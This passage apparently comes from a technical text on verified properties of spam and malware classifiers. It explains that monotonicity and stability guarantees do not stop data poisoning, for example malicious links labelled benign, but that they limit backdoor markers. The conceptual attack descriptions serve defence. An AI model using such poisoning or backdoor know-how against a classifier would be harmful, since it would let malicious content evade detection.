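None of these properties prevents poisoning, in which an attacker gets misleading examples into the training data. For example, a spammer might get many malicious links labelled as benign. The trained classifier could then give similar links a score of −3 and still satisfy every property, because the verifier checks how scores relate to one another and isn't given the links' true labels. For spam links, poisoning could also affect the choice of properties, since Chen and colleagues took the monotone directions from the data.

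The guarantees do limit the use of poisoning to plant a backdoor, a marker that makes any malicious file look benign when added to it. A monotone detector cannot learn such a marker from any training data, provided that adding it never lowers a feature. Stability limits how much a marker in one easily changed feature can affect the score. But an attacker who can teach the classifier to give a whole family of malware low scores does not need a marker. A required minimum score would prevent this for the inputs it covers, if the defender wrote the requirement without relying on the poisoned data.
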